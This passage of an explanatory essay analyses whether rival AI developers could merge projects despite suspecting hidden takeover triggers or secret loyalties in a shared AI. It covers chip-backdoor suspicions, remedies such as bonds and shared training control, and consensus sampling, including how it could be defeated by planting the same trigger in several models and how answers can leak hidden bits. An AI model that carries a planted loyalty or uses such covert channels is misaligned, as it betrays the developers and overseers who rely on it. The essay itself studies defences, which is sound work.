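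Nvidia denied the allegation immediately and later expanded on this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a hidden switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor made users less confident in the system. Nvidia had a commercial reason not to install a backdoor, but it would have issued the same denial if it had installed one.

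According to Notebookcheck, Chinese regulators informally told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, on security grounds, to stop placing new H20 orders. In the quarter to October, H20 sales were about $50 million, roughly 1% of the spring figure.

Other causes also contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended a few days before the summons, so the suspicion can't explain that loss. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese officials were angry at the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for saying that the United States wanted China to keep using its fourth-best chip. The officials also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In the *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia's chief financial officer said large orders never came because of geopolitics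 and growing competition in China.

Suspicion and competition may have worked together. As Chinese chips improved, China had less to gain from buying H20s, so less suspicion would have been enough to make it refuse. Alternatively, the regulators may have cared little about backdoors and cited them as a respectable reason to support Chinese manufacturers. The public evidence fits either explanation.

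Trade in Nvidia's chips later partly recovered. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them in November 2026. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) identifies these as the H200, a more powerful model than the H20. Buyers with a lot to gain should tolerate more suspicion. The H200 sales are consistent with that, but changes in government policy could explain them equally well.

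A chip buyer also risks much less than a party to a merger. The buyer keeps its other equipment and can stop buying at any time, whereas a party to a completed merger has nothing to go back to.

### Ways to make a merger safer

A remedy can make a trigger less likely, which lowers q, or make an attack less damaging, which allows the merger to go ahead despite more suspicion.

A quiet start to a gradual transfer is weak evidence of honesty, because a patient holder of a trigger will wait until the transfer is over. Suppose a quarter of all holders would be impatient enough to use the trigger when the transfer is half finished. If nothing has happened by then, the suspected probability that a trigger exists falls from 40% to 33%. The greater benefit of a slow transfer may be that the suspicious partner can keep auditing, with improving tools, while it still has its own systems to fall back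 on.

A smaller joint project may help less than it appears to. Suppose the parties merge only half of what they have. An honest merger then raises the partner's payoff by 7.5 instead of 15, and an attack lowers it by 14 instead of 28. Both amounts have halved, so the partner's limit is still 35%. The holder's calculation doesn't change either, because its potential gain and loss have also halved. A fixed penalty, such as a fine or prison sentence, would deter the holder more in the smaller project.

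A small project is much safer if it provides most of the benefits while putting few resources at risk. For example, two developers could share safety research but keep control of their own data centres. If the project brought 60% of the gains from a full merger with 20% of the possible loss, the partner would get 44 if its rival was honest and 29.4 after an attack. It could then join despite a suspicion of up to 62%. Success on a small project may also help the developers trust each other more when they discuss a larger merger.

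A bond is a kind of hostage that can compensate the victim. Suppose each party deposits 15 with a custodian, who pays it to the other party after an attack. This is too little to deter a holder with r at 0.8. But if the custodian always pays, the partner gets 22 after an attack instead of 7, and its limit rises from 35% to 54%. If the custodian has only an even chance of paying, the limit is 42%, still enough to save a merger when q is 40%.

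However, paying the bond to the victim gives each party a reason to claim falsely that it has been attacked. The custodian could give the money to charity instead. That would deter attacks equally well and remove the reason to lie, but the victim would get no compensation.

Shared control of training is meant to stop anyone from planting a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government and its suppliers strictly limit who can change an AI system, keep records that nobody can secretly alter, run programmes to catch malicious insiders, and document where all the training data came from. In a joint project, the parties could also require both to approve every change.

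Preventing triggers helps the merger more than finding the same number afterwards. If controls stop half of the rivals who would have planted a trigger, suspicion falls from 40% to 20%, because those rivals become harmless partners. If an audit instead catches half of the triggers, suspicion falls only to 25%, because the rivals who are caught drop out and the remaining guilty ones are part of a smaller pool.

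Good records also protect an honest party from false accusations. Their main weakness is that they cover only work done inside the joint project. If one party brings a model or a large dataset it prepared earlier, the other may have no reliable record of how it was made. Rebuilding everything from scratch within the project would solve this but would throw away much of what each party has to offer.

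### Comparing separately built models

The parties could build separate models and act only on answers that the models agree on. Kalai and colleagues developed a method for this, called consensus sampling, that doesn't require anyone to know which models are safe. It uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and take an answer from it.
2. Calculate how likely each model was to give that answer.
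3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. After a rejection, start again, and give no answer after R failed attempts.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third has a trigger and gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. The safe models would each give that answer only 0.01% of the time, so the method accepts the harmful answer about once in 3,000 attempts. The method accepts an ordinary answer about 98% of the time if the three models would give it with probabilities of 2%, 2% and 1.8%.

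Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the safest s models. To get past the method, someone would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the k models, or two out of three in this example.

A test of consensus sampling used images from three sources, one of which secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. With one attempt, it returned no picture for 37% of the prompts, but with four attempts it always returned a picture. This was a simple check that the method works as expected, and the hidden messages weren't designed to defeat it.

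The method needs safe models that often give the same answers. For long pieces of text, two honest models may almost never choose the same words, so the method would usually give no answer. It suits yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers much better. Each response can also leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits of information, or about 2.3 bits when R is 4. This could add up in an AI that answers millions of questions. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to AI agents that take many connected actions, as a joint AI would.

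*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) found that consensus sampling becomes much less secure if an adversary controls the unsafe models. It proposes a version that tracks rejected answers and excludes models that seem unsafe for a particular task.

Two rivals that each build one model can assume only that one of them is safe. The limit on harmful answers still holds, but either party can make the method give no answer by having its own model always disagree. In effect, the comparison turns a takeover trigger into a disabling trigger, which is a large improvement because a party gains nothing by stopping a system it depends on. A third model from an independent developer would also help, if the rivals could agree on who should build it.

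The drawback is that the parties have to keep building separate models, which is part of what they hoped to avoid. Suppose this reduces the value of an honest merger to each party by 5, to 45, and each could recover 30 if the other blocked the system. The partner would then accept a suspicion of up to 67%, almost twice the limit for a single joint AI.

### Reasons for less suspicion

A party may overestimate q by counting every trigger its rival might have, when only triggers the rival would fire matter. With an even split, the rival would fire only if r is above 44%. If a party thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival has a trigger, but expects half of all holders to consider theirs too unreliable to fire, q is only 20%.

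Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which an AI develops harmful goals that nobody gave it. Besides the possibility of checking one company's AI against another's, he gives four reasons:

- Defenders may be able to copy an attacker's method and learn what traces it leaves. An attacker also has to check that the loyalty works, so there must be some way to detect it.
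- Attackers will probably use AI researchers to create the loyalty, and have to tell them what to do. Defenders can look for those instructions in the records of conversations between people and AIs.
- Once defenders trace a loyalty to the person responsible, they can stop that person from trying again. Finding one misaligned AI does nothing to stop the next from being misaligned too.
- A secret loyalty has to serve somebody. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 people whom defenders should worry about most, or 500 to 2,000 if they include every insider with access to training.

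*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also argues that defenders benefit from a secret loyalty having a specific beneficiary. This argument is especially strong in a merger, where each party has one main suspect, the other. Searching the records should also be easier in a joint project, provided each party lets the other read its conversations with the AIs that help build the system.

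The argument about catching someone once is much weaker here. An employee who fails can lose their job and face prosecution, but if a takeover succeeds, the partner may have no way to punish anyone. Banerjee also admits that a foreign government is harder to exclude than an employee, and calls his own argument about copying the attacker's method weak.

Even if secret loyalties are easier to stop than misalignment, they may still be hard to stop. Banerjee isn't confident that the leading companies are using the monitoring and security that his argument depends on. Refusing to merge also doesn't remove the risk of misalignment, since two rivals that stay separate can each build a misaligned AI. It does remove the risk of a trigger in the joint AI, so a cautious party could reasonably give that smaller danger more weight when deciding whether to merge.

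Suspicion doesn't always stop people from relying on something useful. Many of Crypto AG's customers kept buying its machines despite public hints that they were compromised, though the Soviet Union and China rightly avoided them.
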